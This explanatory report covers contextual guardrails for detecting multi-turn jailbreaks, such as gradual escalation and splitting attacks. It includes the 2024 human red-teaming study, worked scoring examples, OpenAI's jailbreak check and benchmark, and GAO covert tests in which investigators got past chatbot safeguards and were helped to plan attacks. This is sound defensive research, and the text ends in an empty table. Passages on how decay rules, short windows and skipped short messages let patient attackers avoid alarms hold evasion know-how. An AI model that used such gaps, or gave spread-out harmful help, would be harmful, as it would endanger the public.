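# Contextual guardrails: how AI safeguards use conversation history to detect multi-turn jailbreaks

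## What is a contextual guardrail, and why is checking each message alone not enough?

A contextual guardrail is a safeguard for an AI chatbot that checks each new message in the context of the earlier conversation. Companies that run chatbots on large language models (programs such as Claude or GPT that produce text in reply to text) forbid some kinds of help, including instructions for making explosives, and use filters to enforce the ban. Many of those filters check one message at a time, so a user can get around them by spreading a forbidden request over several messages, none of which looks alarming on its own. Contextual guardrails are designed to detect requests spread out in this way.

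A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The conversation history is every turn before the message being checked. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give help that its rules forbid, and in a multi-turn jailbreak the harmful aim is spread over several turns. In this report, the term covers only what a user can do by typing, although MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also counts tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

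A guardrail is a safeguard that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block, limit or flag it. A contextual guardrail bases its decision on the conversation history as well as the current message.

### What the model reads and what the filter reads

The model behind a chatbot usually doesn't store earlier messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with each request, with the new message at the end. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes instead. Either way, the model computes its reply from the whole conversation, which is why it can respond to a request like "make it shorter" that means nothing on its own.

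If a user writes "make it shorter," a filter that receives only the newest message has just those three words to check. It has less information than the model it protects, and improving the filter can't make up for the missing text.

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, give the notation. Let u stand for a user message, r for a reply and t for the number of the current turn. What a guardrail could read at that point is

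H_t = {(u_1, r_1), (u_2, r_2), ..., u_t}

which ends in a lone u_t because the model has not answered yet. A per-message check is a function f(u_t). A contextual check is a function f(H_t). (Albrethsen and colleagues credit existing defences with slightly more, f(u_t, r_{t-1}), which adds the model's previous reply. Anything older is still missing.)

Checking each message alone assumes that the current message contains everything needed to judge safety. In symbols, P(unsafe | H_t) = P(unsafe | u_t), meaning that the conversation history H_t adds no information about safety once the current message u_t is known. Albrethsen and colleagues call this the Markov property, after the processes in probability theory whose next step depends only on the present state.

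*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety advice, includes an experiment that is closely relevant to this assumption, though it doesn't involve jailbreaks. The researchers made two versions of each of 60 conversations, changing one earlier user message and keeping the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies identical. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 m of clearance and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 m or 2.00 m tall. Four models answered every version three times. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message made it dangerous and in 85.0% when it did not, compared with 3.3% and 73.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded all the replies, including its own, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap between versions exceeded 60 percentage points for all four models.

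Both versions of the conversation end in the same message, so a per-message filter f(u_t) receives the same input and must return the same verdict for both. If that message should be blocked in one version and allowed in the other, the filter will always get one of them wrong.

A filter that sees the history may still use it poorly. In principle, f(H_t) can do at least as well as a filter that sees only u_t, since it could ignore everything else, but a real classifier can miss weak signs of an attack in a long, mostly harmless transcript.

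The word "stateless" causes some confusion in this literature. A stateless guardrail keeps nothing between checks, whereas a stateful one stores a summary of earlier turns. A stateless guardrail can still be contextual if developers send it the whole transcript each time, as they do with Claude. Many writers use "stateless" for filters that read one message at a time, and Albrethsen and colleagues apply it even to large guard models that reread the entire conversation at every turn. This report treats being stateless and being contextual as separate properties.

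### Two ways to spread a harmful aim over several turns

In gradual escalation, the conversation starts with a harmless request, and each later request goes a little further. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a request it would refuse as an opening message can seem like a natural next step. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes sessions of this type that begin as routine help and move gradually towards a prohibited goal, and others in which the user keeps reframing a restricted request until the model partially helps instead of refusing.

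In a splitting attack, the user breaks a prohibited request into narrow questions, each with an acceptable answer, and then combines the answers. No message needs to be more suspicious than the last, and the conversation may not drift at all. The harm comes from the combined replies, so a guardrail has to track what the model has already revealed as well as where the user seems to be heading.

Mishra and colleagues formally define this shared idea, which they call conversational risk accumulation. Let g be any risk score between 0 and 1 that is computed from one turn alone, with an alarm threshold τ. A conversation shows conversational risk accumulation if it violates the policy as a whole, g stays below τ on every turn, and some other score G that also uses the history crosses its own threshold θ.

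This definition is relative to the per-message filter. If τ is low enough, the filter catches every attack, but it also flags many people who ask the same innocent questions for innocent reasons, which is the main objection to making the old filters stricter. The clause about G is also too easy to satisfy by itself, because a score that raised the alarm in every conversation would pass. The definition is useful only with a limit on false alarms, which Mishra and colleagues impose when they test their own system.

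Checking the reply as well as the request helps but doesn't solve the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, point out that in a multi-turn jailbreak neither a single request nor the reply to it may contain enough evidence of a violation. The evidence is the combination of an objective the user set up earlier, a later message that continues it, and substantive help from the model. They say most guard models still classify prompts, replies or turns individually and then combine the verdicts. Some accept the full history as input, but even then, they argue, the verdict doesn't refer to the order of events.

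### Where a safeguard can use the history

An external classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the text going into or out of the main one. It has only the history that the operator passes to it. Making it consider context can take only a small change, at least in principle. The original release of Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, scores individual messages. *TRACE* (2026) gave it the whole conversation after each reply and instructed it to consider how the requests were evolving and what they were building towards. If it flagged the reply, a standard refusal was sent instead.

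The second place is inside the protected model. As a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. Because the model has already processed the earlier turns, the probe can pick up traces of them without rereading the transcript. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes basically all guardrails that act during the model's own processing as classifiers that work on internal features. An operator needs access to the model's internals to build a probe, so a company that only rents someone else's model can't build one.

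Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Li, Chen and colleagues count this training as a defence, alongside external guard models and interventions while the model runs. It isn't a guardrail in the sense used here, because no separate system does the checking. The model already has the full conversation history, but the earlier turns of an attack have already influenced it by the time it needs to refuse.

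### The 2024 human jailbreak study

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024), published in August 2024, reported the results of a large test at Scale AI, a data company that also runs model evaluations. The test showed how poorly refusal training could work against attacks spread over several turns. Its percentages are a poor guide to the frontier models of 2026, but much of the later work on multi-turn attacks builds on it.

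At the time, researchers mostly tested defences with automated attacks limited to a single turn. Several defences had brought the attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the forbidden help, close to zero. The Scale AI team hired experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to jailbreak four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, through an ordinary chat window. For each of 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a standard test set, up to three people tried independently for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and then a GPT-4o classifier had to confirm every success.

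The people succeeded on 51.7%, 70.4%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the tasks, depending on the defence. The successful conversations, together with others from a separate test on biosecurity knowledge, became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 each.

The headline claim of success above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attack fairly describes two of the four defences. Against LAT, no single automated attack did better than 5.8% (all six combined reached 10.0%), while people reached 75.4%. CYGNET's developers reported a rate of zero in their own tests, and people reached 70.4%, although the test conditions may have differed. The defence with the 87.9% figure was already weak, since the automated attacks combined had broken it on 68.3% of tasks. Attack success against the remaining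 defence, RR, also rose sharply, from 8.3% to 51.7%, but stayed below 70%.

The difference should not all be credited to the number of turns, because the attackers were also inventive people who had half an hour and could vary the model's randomness setting. Li, Han and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The best sign that turns mattered is that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one, but nobody had the same people try with a single message, which would have isolated the effect of turns. The study shows that training a model to refuse did not protect it across a conversation. The team applied no guard models, so it did not test whether an external filter with access to the history would have caught those conversations.

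### Recall, precision and false alarms

Attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed. It can't fully describe a guardrail, because one that blocked every conversation would reduce the rate to zero. Four other measures, all calculated from one table of counts, distinguish useful caution from indiscriminate blocking.

Albrethsen and colleagues, most of them at the company Highflame, tested their DeepContext guardrail on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. They report a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86, which works out to about 174 jailbreaks caught and about 28 harmless conversations wrongly flagged.

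| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 174 | 36 | 210 |
| Harmless conversations | 28 | 772 | 800 |

Recall is the share of attacks the guardrail caught, which was 174 of 210, or 83%. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, which was 174 of 202, or 86%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flagged, which was 28 of 800, or 3.5%.

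F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). DeepContext's F1 was 0.84. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guardrail needs both high precision and high recall to score well. In the same test, Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, had a precision of 0.84, almost the same as DeepContext's, but a recall of only 0.36. Its F1 was 0.51, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.60.

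Recall and attack success rate are related, but neither can be inferred from the other. The model may refuse an attack that the guardrail misses, and an attack counted as caught may have done part of its harm before the guardrail flagged it.

Precision needs the most careful interpretation because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. Jailbreaks made up about a fifth of the conversations above, a far larger share than any ordinary chat service is likely to face. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, and the guardrail kept the same recall and false-positive rate, then out of 100,000 conversations it would catch 83 of the 100 attacks and flag about 3,500 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 86% to roughly 2%.

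## How does earlier context change the reading of a question about explosives?

A question about explosives can come from a chemistry student, a novelist or someone who wants to build a bomb, and its wording often doesn't reveal which. Earlier turns give a guardrail more evidence, but that evidence can be misleading because people with ordinary reasons for asking sometimes have conversations that look a lot like attacks.

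Suppose two users each have a six-turn conversation with an AI system. The first wants instructions for making an explosive and opens with general chemistry. The second is writing a novel about a disaster at a nineteenth-century mine. A per-message filter gives each message a risk score r between 0 and 1 and blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. The conversations, scores and thresholds are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of how any real guardrail performs.

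| Turn | The first user asks | r | The novelist asks | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About general chemistry | 0.05 | About general chemistry | 0.05 |
| 2 | About the history of mining | 0.10 | About deaths in mine explosions, for a novel | 0.20 |
| 3 | Why mining explosives changed over time | 0.20 | What survivors would have seen and heard | 0.25 |
| 4 | How the people who handled them worked | 0.30 | How an inquiry would have looked for the cause | 0.20 |
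| 5 | For practical detail, which the model declines to give | 0.40 | How a character who handles explosives would talk about his job | 0.30 |
| 6 | For the same detail, with a new reason | 0.45 | Whether a draft of the explosion scene is believable | 0.25 |

No message scores above 0.45, so the filter blocks nothing. It is right about the novelist and wrong about the first user.

Suppose the first user's message at turn 5 only asks for more detail on the last answer. After the first four turns, that is a request for practical detail about explosives. The novelist could send the same words after her own turn 5 to ask for more dialogue. A score of 0.40 is therefore a generous assumption for the per-message filter, which might well score such a message close to 0.

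### Adding up the scores

One simple way to use the history is to keep a running score. At each turn the guardrail takes its previous total, shrinks it by a fifth and adds the new message's score:

s_t = 0.8 s_(t-1) + r_t

The total starts at 0, and the guardrail raises an alarm when it reaches 0.8.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's total | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
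| Novelist's total | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The first user sets off the alarm at turn 5, where the calculation is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.84. If the guardrail checks each message before the model answers, it can block the fifth reply, but the first four have already gone out.

The novelist triggers a false alarm at turn 6. None of her messages scores above 0.30, but enough of them are mildly suspicious that their scores add up. After turn 4 her total is slightly higher than the first user's (0.554 against 0.550), so at that point the rule gives no reason to treat them differently.

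Raising the alarm threshold to 0.9 would avoid flagging the novelist and still catch the first user, one turn later. A simpler fix is to drop the running score and lower the per-message filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which would block the first user at turn 5 and never block the novelist. The example therefore doesn't show that adding up scores works better than a stricter filter, and with invented numbers either method can perform better. If the first user's last two messages had each scored 0.30, for instance, the stricter filter would have missed the whole conversation, while the running score would have reached 0.89 at turn 6.

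Whatever numbers are chosen, the rule can only add up the scores it receives. If the filter gave the first user's vague message at turn 5 a score of 0, the total would drop to 0.44 and the guardrail would let the message through, even though it is the first request for practical detail. The guardrail would not raise the alarm until turn 6, when the total just reaches 0.80. A guardrail therefore has to use the history when it scores each message, as well as when it adds up the scores.

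The rule also doesn't detect escalation as such. Put the first user's scores in reverse order, so that the conversation starts at 0.45 and calms down to 0.05, and the alarm comes at turn 3, two turns earlier than before. What the rule measures is how much suspicion has built up recently, whichever way the conversation is heading. (A guardrail can also learn from examples how to update its record, instead of using a fixed factor like 0.8.)

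### Why a rule that forgets must tolerate some suspicion

Shrinking the old total at every turn makes the rule forget. A message counts in full when it arrives, at 80% one turn later, at 64% after two turns and at about half after three. Written out in full, the total is

s_t = r_t + 0.8 r_(t-1) + 0.8² r_(t-2) + ... + 0.8^(t-1) r_1

Now suppose that every message gets the same score r. The total becomes r times a geometric series:

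s_t = r (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ... + 0.8^(t-1)) = r (1 - 0.8^t) / (1 - 0.8) = 5r (1 - 0.8^t)

As the conversation goes on, 0.8^t shrinks towards 0 and the total approaches r / (1 - 0.8), or 5r, without exceeding it. At 5r, the rule would remove a fifth of the total each turn, which equals the r that it adds.

With the alarm threshold at 0.8, a constant score of 0.16 or less never triggers the alarm, however long the conversation, because the total always stays below 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. Higher constant scores do trigger it, at turn 13 for a score of 0.17, turn 8 for 0.20 and turn 4 for 0.30.

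If the shrinking factor is λ and the alarm threshold is θ, the highest constant score the rule allows is (1 - λ)θ. Setting λ to 0 discards all earlier scores, which turns the rule back into a per-message filter that allows anything below θ. If λ is 1, earlier scores never shrink, so any constant score above 0 will trigger the alarm in a long enough conversation. At a constant 0.05, the score both users got for a general chemistry question, the total would reach 0.8 at turn 16.

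A sliding window, the fixed number of most recent turns that a guardrail reads, has the same property. If the guardrail adds up the last k scores, a constant score of r gives a total of kr, so the alarm doesn't trigger as long as r is below θ/k. A five-turn window with a threshold of 0.8 also puts the boundary at 0.16, so the decay factor of 0.8 works roughly like a five-turn window, except that older turns fade gradually instead of dropping out.

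If a rule gives older turns progressively smaller weights that add up to a finite total W, it will tolerate any constant score below θ/W, where θ is the flagging threshold. If the weights shrink too slowly to have a finite total, the rule will eventually flag any conversation that stays even slightly suspicious for long enough. Whoever sets up the guardrail therefore has to decide how much steady suspicion to accept. A high level lets a patient attacker sustain more suspicious behavior without being flagged, while a low one will flag chemistry teachers and crime writers, whose ordinary conversations may stay above it. On a large service, even a small share of false alarms affects many people.

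### What separates the two conversations

Reducing each turn to a single number discards much of what distinguishes the novelist's conversation from the first user's. A guardrail that reads the text can look for the user's stated purpose, a move from explanation to execution, a return to a refused request, and what the model has already disclosed. Each of these signals is useful but can be misleading.

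The novelist mentions her novel at turn 2, and her later requests fit it. She asks what people saw, how an inquiry worked and how a character talks, none of which would help anyone make an explosive. The first user gives no new reason until the model has refused. But an attacker can claim to be a novelist as easily as a real one can. The garage conversations in *DailySafe* were easier in this respect, since a driver has no motive to lie about a car's height. The lack of a stated purpose is also weak evidence, because many people ask chatbots questions without explaining why. Checking whether later requests fit the stated purpose is probably better than taking it at face value, though a classifier could wrongly flag a careful novelist who wants more accuracy than is usual in fiction.

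The first user moves from asking why explosives behave as they do to asking what a person would have to do. This shift is the most direct of the four signs because the rules forbid practical help. Testers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a similar progression on ten chatbots, posing as distressed users and gradually steering the conversation towards violence. Android Authority reported that many of the chatbots would help plan an attack. But a good chemistry course also moves from theory to practice, and a quarry engineer may ask practical questions from start to finish. An attacker who splits a request into narrow factual questions, meanwhile, may never visibly move beyond the explanation stage.

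When the model declines at turn 5, the first user comes back at turn 6 with the same request and a different reason. Government investigators in the United States have since shown how little a refusal can achieve if nothing follows from it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, released on 18 November 2026, gives the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the four chatbots, chosen at random, faced a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators triggered safeguards on all four, got past them, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. (The Verge had published its own report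 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and explosives that May.)

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. GAO withheld its prompts and methods, so outsiders can't check whether a record of earlier refusals would have exposed the investigators. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of that claim.

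Returning to a refused request is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it looks, because models also refuse innocent questions, and people rephrase questions that the model has misunderstood. Anthropic tells users in its *Usage Policy* that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". If a guardrail counts every earlier refusal against the user, one mistaken refusal can lead to another, made with more confidence.

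The model's own replies matter because a later question may ask for the one piece that earlier answers left out. By turn 5 of the first conversation, the guardrail should assess how much of a usable set of instructions the transcript already contains and whether the next reply would complete it. Counting disclosures can overstate the danger, since much of what a model explains about chemistry is in textbooks and some of it may be wrong. GAO's investigators received inaccurate maps, among other errors. Counting can also understate the danger, because the guardrail has no access to what the user learned elsewhere. The investigators built their plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. If auditors with the full record have trouble separating these sources,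 a guardrail reading a live conversation is unlikely to do it well.

### How company policies classify explosives

A guardrail also needs a rule to enforce, and the three largest chatbot developers in the United States write theirs differently.

Anthropic's usage policy bans explosives in two clauses. One covers developing, producing, designing or testing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials". The other lists "explosive or improvised explosive devices" together with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reported a revision of the policy effective 12 November 2026. An earlier version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, put only "high-yield explosives" beside those four kinds of weapon. That version also banned explosives in general in a separate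 clause, so the change affects how Anthropic groups small devices more than whether it allows them.

A single line of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive).

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* don't name explosives, but they list "guides for building weapons" under dangerous activities, next to instructions for buying illegal drugs. Google's broader *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no category for explosives either. Its nearest provisions cover violent extremism and instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances.

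Google's rules give more weight to purpose than the other two do. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and it considers the same kinds of use when it evaluates Gemini's replies. A classifier applying those rules to the novelist's messages has to identify her purpose, which she states only once, at turn 2, so a filter that reads only the current message can't apply the exception properly from turn 3 onwards.

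Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording, the novelist's question is allowed simply because she isn't developing a weapon. The quarry engineer's position is less clear. Anthropic writes that its policy does not categorically exclude any industry as long as the use complies with the policy, but its weapons section contains no exception for commercial blasting. OpenAI can grant case-by-case exceptions to specific partners, but this does little for someone with an ordinary account and a routine work question.

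These policies list conventional explosives alongside chemical and biological weapons, for which AI companies reserve some of their strictest safeguards, but they don't establish that explosives get the same protection. A company can enforce different parts of the same ban with very different systems. Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards "in select domains" without listing the domains, and the two programmes it names for users who need adjusted safeguards cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted up to August 2026, puts "conventional weapons development" in a separate category from biological misuse. That suggests that Anthropic handles them as distinct problems, but it doesn't show which classifiers check a question about explosives. OpenAI's policy doesn't assign safeguards to kinds of weapon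 either. Applying a result for a biological-weapons classifier to explosives would therefore require a separate test.

Written bans also depend on someone detecting violations. In its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page that accompanies the rules, Google describes a combination of automated systems and human review that looks for "activity and behavior" suggesting misuse. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it acts when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence, and that it may revoke access. OpenAI found out about the best-known case involving explosives afterwards.

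### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven people. Six days later the police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. The Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reported that his searches were about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He asked the chatbot a series of questions the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device (MPR News, 2025).

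How much ChatGPT helped is harder to establish. OpenAI said in a statement published by Carrier Management (2025) that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* noted that officials did not disclose what the chatbot had told the suspect about explosives or firearms. The experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted disagreed about whether the case should raise concerns about the safe use of AI.

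OpenAI's defence could be true of every answer and still leave out the main issue for a contextual guardrail, which is the combination of questions. Asking whether fireworks are legal in Arizona is unremarkable on its own but more concerning in a series of questions about acquiring and using explosive materials, and a warning attached to each reply does not address that combination. A fair counterargument is that a determined person could have found the same public facts with a search engine. Anthropic raised a similar doubt about GAO's tests. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

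Nobody at OpenAI checked the logs for Livelsberger's questions until after the attack, according to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026). The public record doesn't include the full sequence of questions and replies, so we can't tell whether a guardrail that read the whole conversation would have stopped him, or at which question.

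## How does a guardrail read earlier messages as text?

The simplest contextual guardrail sends the recent conversation as plain text to a second model, which checks whether the conversation breaks the rules. The protected model doesn't have to change, and the application usually has the transcript already.

Take the first user's conversation about explosives at the moment the fifth message arrives. The guardrail then does five things:

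1. It collects the first four messages, the four replies and the new message.
2. It labels each one as the user's or the model's.
3. It cuts the transcript to its sliding window, if the conversation has grown longer than that.
4. It gives the remaining text to a classifier, or to a general language model along with a written policy.
5. It compares the score that comes back with a threshold, and blocks or flags the message if the score is high enough.

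The choice in the fourth step affects how easily the rules can change. A conventional classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires new examples and more training. A general language model can read the rules as part of its input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open model trained to do this, using definitions and thresholds that the developer supplies. An operator can add an exception for fiction by writing a sentence in the policy, although the model may apply it badly.

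### OpenAI's jailbreak check

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents one such check in Guardrails, an open-source package that developers can add to their own applications. The check reads up to 10 recent turns by default, and setting that number to 1 makes it a per-message filter. The developer also chooses the model that judges the conversation and the confidence score, from 0 to 1, at which the check flags it. The example in the documentation uses GPT-4.1 mini and a threshold of 0.7. In its guide to the JavaScript version, OpenAI recommends starting at 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check flags too many edgy but harmless prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts.

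Both versions return a verdict, a confidence score and the threshold in force. The JavaScript documentation lists two more fields, one recording whether the check used the conversation history and one containing the exact text it analysed. The Python documentation listed them too, until a later code change, *Adding multi-turn support to all LLM based guardrails*, replaced them with a count of the tokens used (the short pieces of text that language models process). Without those fields, a false alarm is harder to investigate, because a token count doesn't show whether an important early message was inside the window. Python developers would be wise to log the analysed text themselves.

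The jailbreak check looks for manipulation, such as role-play or attempts to override instructions, rather than harmful content in general. The JavaScript guide gives a blunt request for bomb-making instructions as an example that the check should *not* flag, because a separate moderation check covers it. The first user's fifth message could get past both checks, since he hasn't deceived anyone yet and asks only for more detail on the last answer. The jailbreak check might detect gradual escalation, which is on its list, but OpenAI's code change didn't give the moderation check a history window. A developer concerned about explosives could instead use the package's custom check, which does have the window and accepts a policy in the developer's own words.

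Google Cloud offers a similar guardrail for customer-service agents, with a policy prompt and a default window of the last 10 messages. Ten messages is only about five turns. The novelist mentions her novel once, at turn 2, and if the newest message counts as one of the ten, that explanation has dropped out of the window by turn 7. A window of ten full turns would keep it until turn 11. (OpenAI doesn't specify whether its "turn" is a single message or a message with its reply.)

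Another Google Cloud default is to skip the policy check for short utterances unless the developer turns it on. This saves money on messages like "yes" and "thanks", but it seems riskier against multi-turn attacks because a short message can also be a request whose whole meaning comes from the previous answer.

Storing recent messages doesn't make a guardrail contextual. Cisco AI Defense keeps each session's latest messages in a buffer and can count repeated suspicious phrases. But its developers caution against calling it a dedicated multi-turn detector, because its inspection functions work only on the messages passed to them.

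### OpenAI's published benchmark

OpenAI tested its check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, drawn at random from a pool of 31,106. The table gives the main results for four judging models. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect check would give 1.

| Judging model | ROC AUC | Precision at 90% recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time |
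|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 7.1 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 3.0 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 1.5 s |

The default model's precision of 0.968 at 90% recall implies a false-positive rate of about 3% (0.90 × (1/0.968 − 1) ≈ 0.03), because attacks and harmless conversations were equally common in the sample. The zero in the next column probably means that over 1% of the harmless conversations shared the model's highest score, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate down to 1% without letting every conversation through. At 95% recall its precision fell to 0.500, which is what a guardrail would get on this sample by flagging every conversation.

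There is more reason to doubt the larger models' near-perfect scores. GPT-4.1 wrote all the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, so a judge could have scored well partly by recognizing GPT-4.1's style. OpenAI started from prompts labelled neither adversarial nor harmful, so the test probably contained few harmless conversations that resemble attacks, like the novelist's.

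The attacks were also unevenly sourced, with three quarters of the pool coming from one collection generated with GPT-4o. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset from the 2024 Scale AI study supplied only 537 of the 18,673 attacks, or about 58 of the 2,000 in a proportional sample. High scores on this mixture are therefore weak evidence of how the check would handle an inventive person. OpenAI's results table also omits recall and false alarms at a threshold of 0.7, the setting a developer is most likely to copy.

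The benchmark figures will also soon be out of date, because OpenAI is retiring every model tested. It will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026 and both GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the GPT-4.1 models. The ten-turn default and the example threshold of 0.7 are still current, but a threshold tuned for one model may not suit the next, because the model itself produces the score. GPT-5 mini did far worse than the older GPT-4.1 on the same test, so developers shouldn't assume that a newer judge is better.

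### One side of the conversation or both?

A guardrail can read the user's messages alone or together with the model's replies. OpenAI's evaluation format, introduced in the code change *Multi-turn jailbreak*, can include both, with a label for each speaker.

Reading only the user's messages takes less compute. If the user writes 40 of the 200 tokens in a typical turn, leaving out the model's replies cuts the text by four fifths. It also prevents the model's long, polite explanations from obscuring the few sentences that show what the user wants.

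But a vague message like the first user's fifth makes sense only beside those explanations. The refusal at turn 5 appears only in the model's reply as well, so a guardrail that reads just the user's side can't tell that turn 6 returns to a refused request, and it has to guess how much the model has disclosed. For attacks that build on earlier answers, reading both sides seems clearly better in principle, although OpenAI's benchmark doesn't compare the two. (A check that runs before the model answers still can't see the newest reply, which is a job for an exchange classifier.)

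### Flagging any turn or judging the whole conversation

Researchers can score a guardrail by giving it the finished conversation and asking for a single verdict, or by running it after every user message and counting the conversation as flagged if any check is positive. OpenAI's evaluation tool uses the first method by default and the second on request, but OpenAI doesn't specify which produced its published results.

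A live guardrail that blocks messages follows the any-turn rule whether its designers think of it that way or not, because it runs at each turn and one alarm is enough to interrupt the user. This gives it more chances to catch an attack and more chances to make a mistake. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks err independently, the probability of at least one false alarm in n turns is

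1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.6% over 10 turns and 39.5% over 50. The true figure should usually be lower, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before, so their errors aren't independent. Even so, a guardrail with a low false-positive rate on finished conversations can have a much higher one in live use.

### The JDPI replay experiment

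In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested what the accumulated history adds under the any-turn rule. Their detector, JDPI, compares the text with typical harmful and harmless examples instead of asking a language model for a verdict.

First, an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, which acts as a position in space. Qiu and Li trained the encoder to place texts with the same label close together and texts with different labels further apart. They then grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same separately for the harmless ones, and kept the centre of each cluster as a "prototype." For a new text, JDPI measures the distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest harmless one. The score is

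p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−d_h/T) gives a simpler form:

p = 1 / [1 + exp((d_h − d_b)/T)]

Only the difference between the two distances matters. For example, if d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.5, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. JDPI flags the text when p reaches a threshold τ, which is the same as requiring

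d_b − d_h ≥ T ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The final threshold of 0.60 flags a text only if it is at least 0.41T closer to a harmful prototype than to a harmless one. A threshold of 0.25 would flag a text even if it were up to 1.10T further from the harmful prototype than from the harmless one.

Qiu and Li replayed 896 conversations, 568 harmful and 328 harmless, from a collection that also supplied about a fifth of OpenAI's attack pool. The attackers disguised words with simple ciphers and spread their instructions over several user messages. The collection contains no model replies, so the "history" here consists only of user messages. The last row of the table shows a separate test in which the detector judged a single-prompt version of the same request. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector missed.

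| What JDPI read | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
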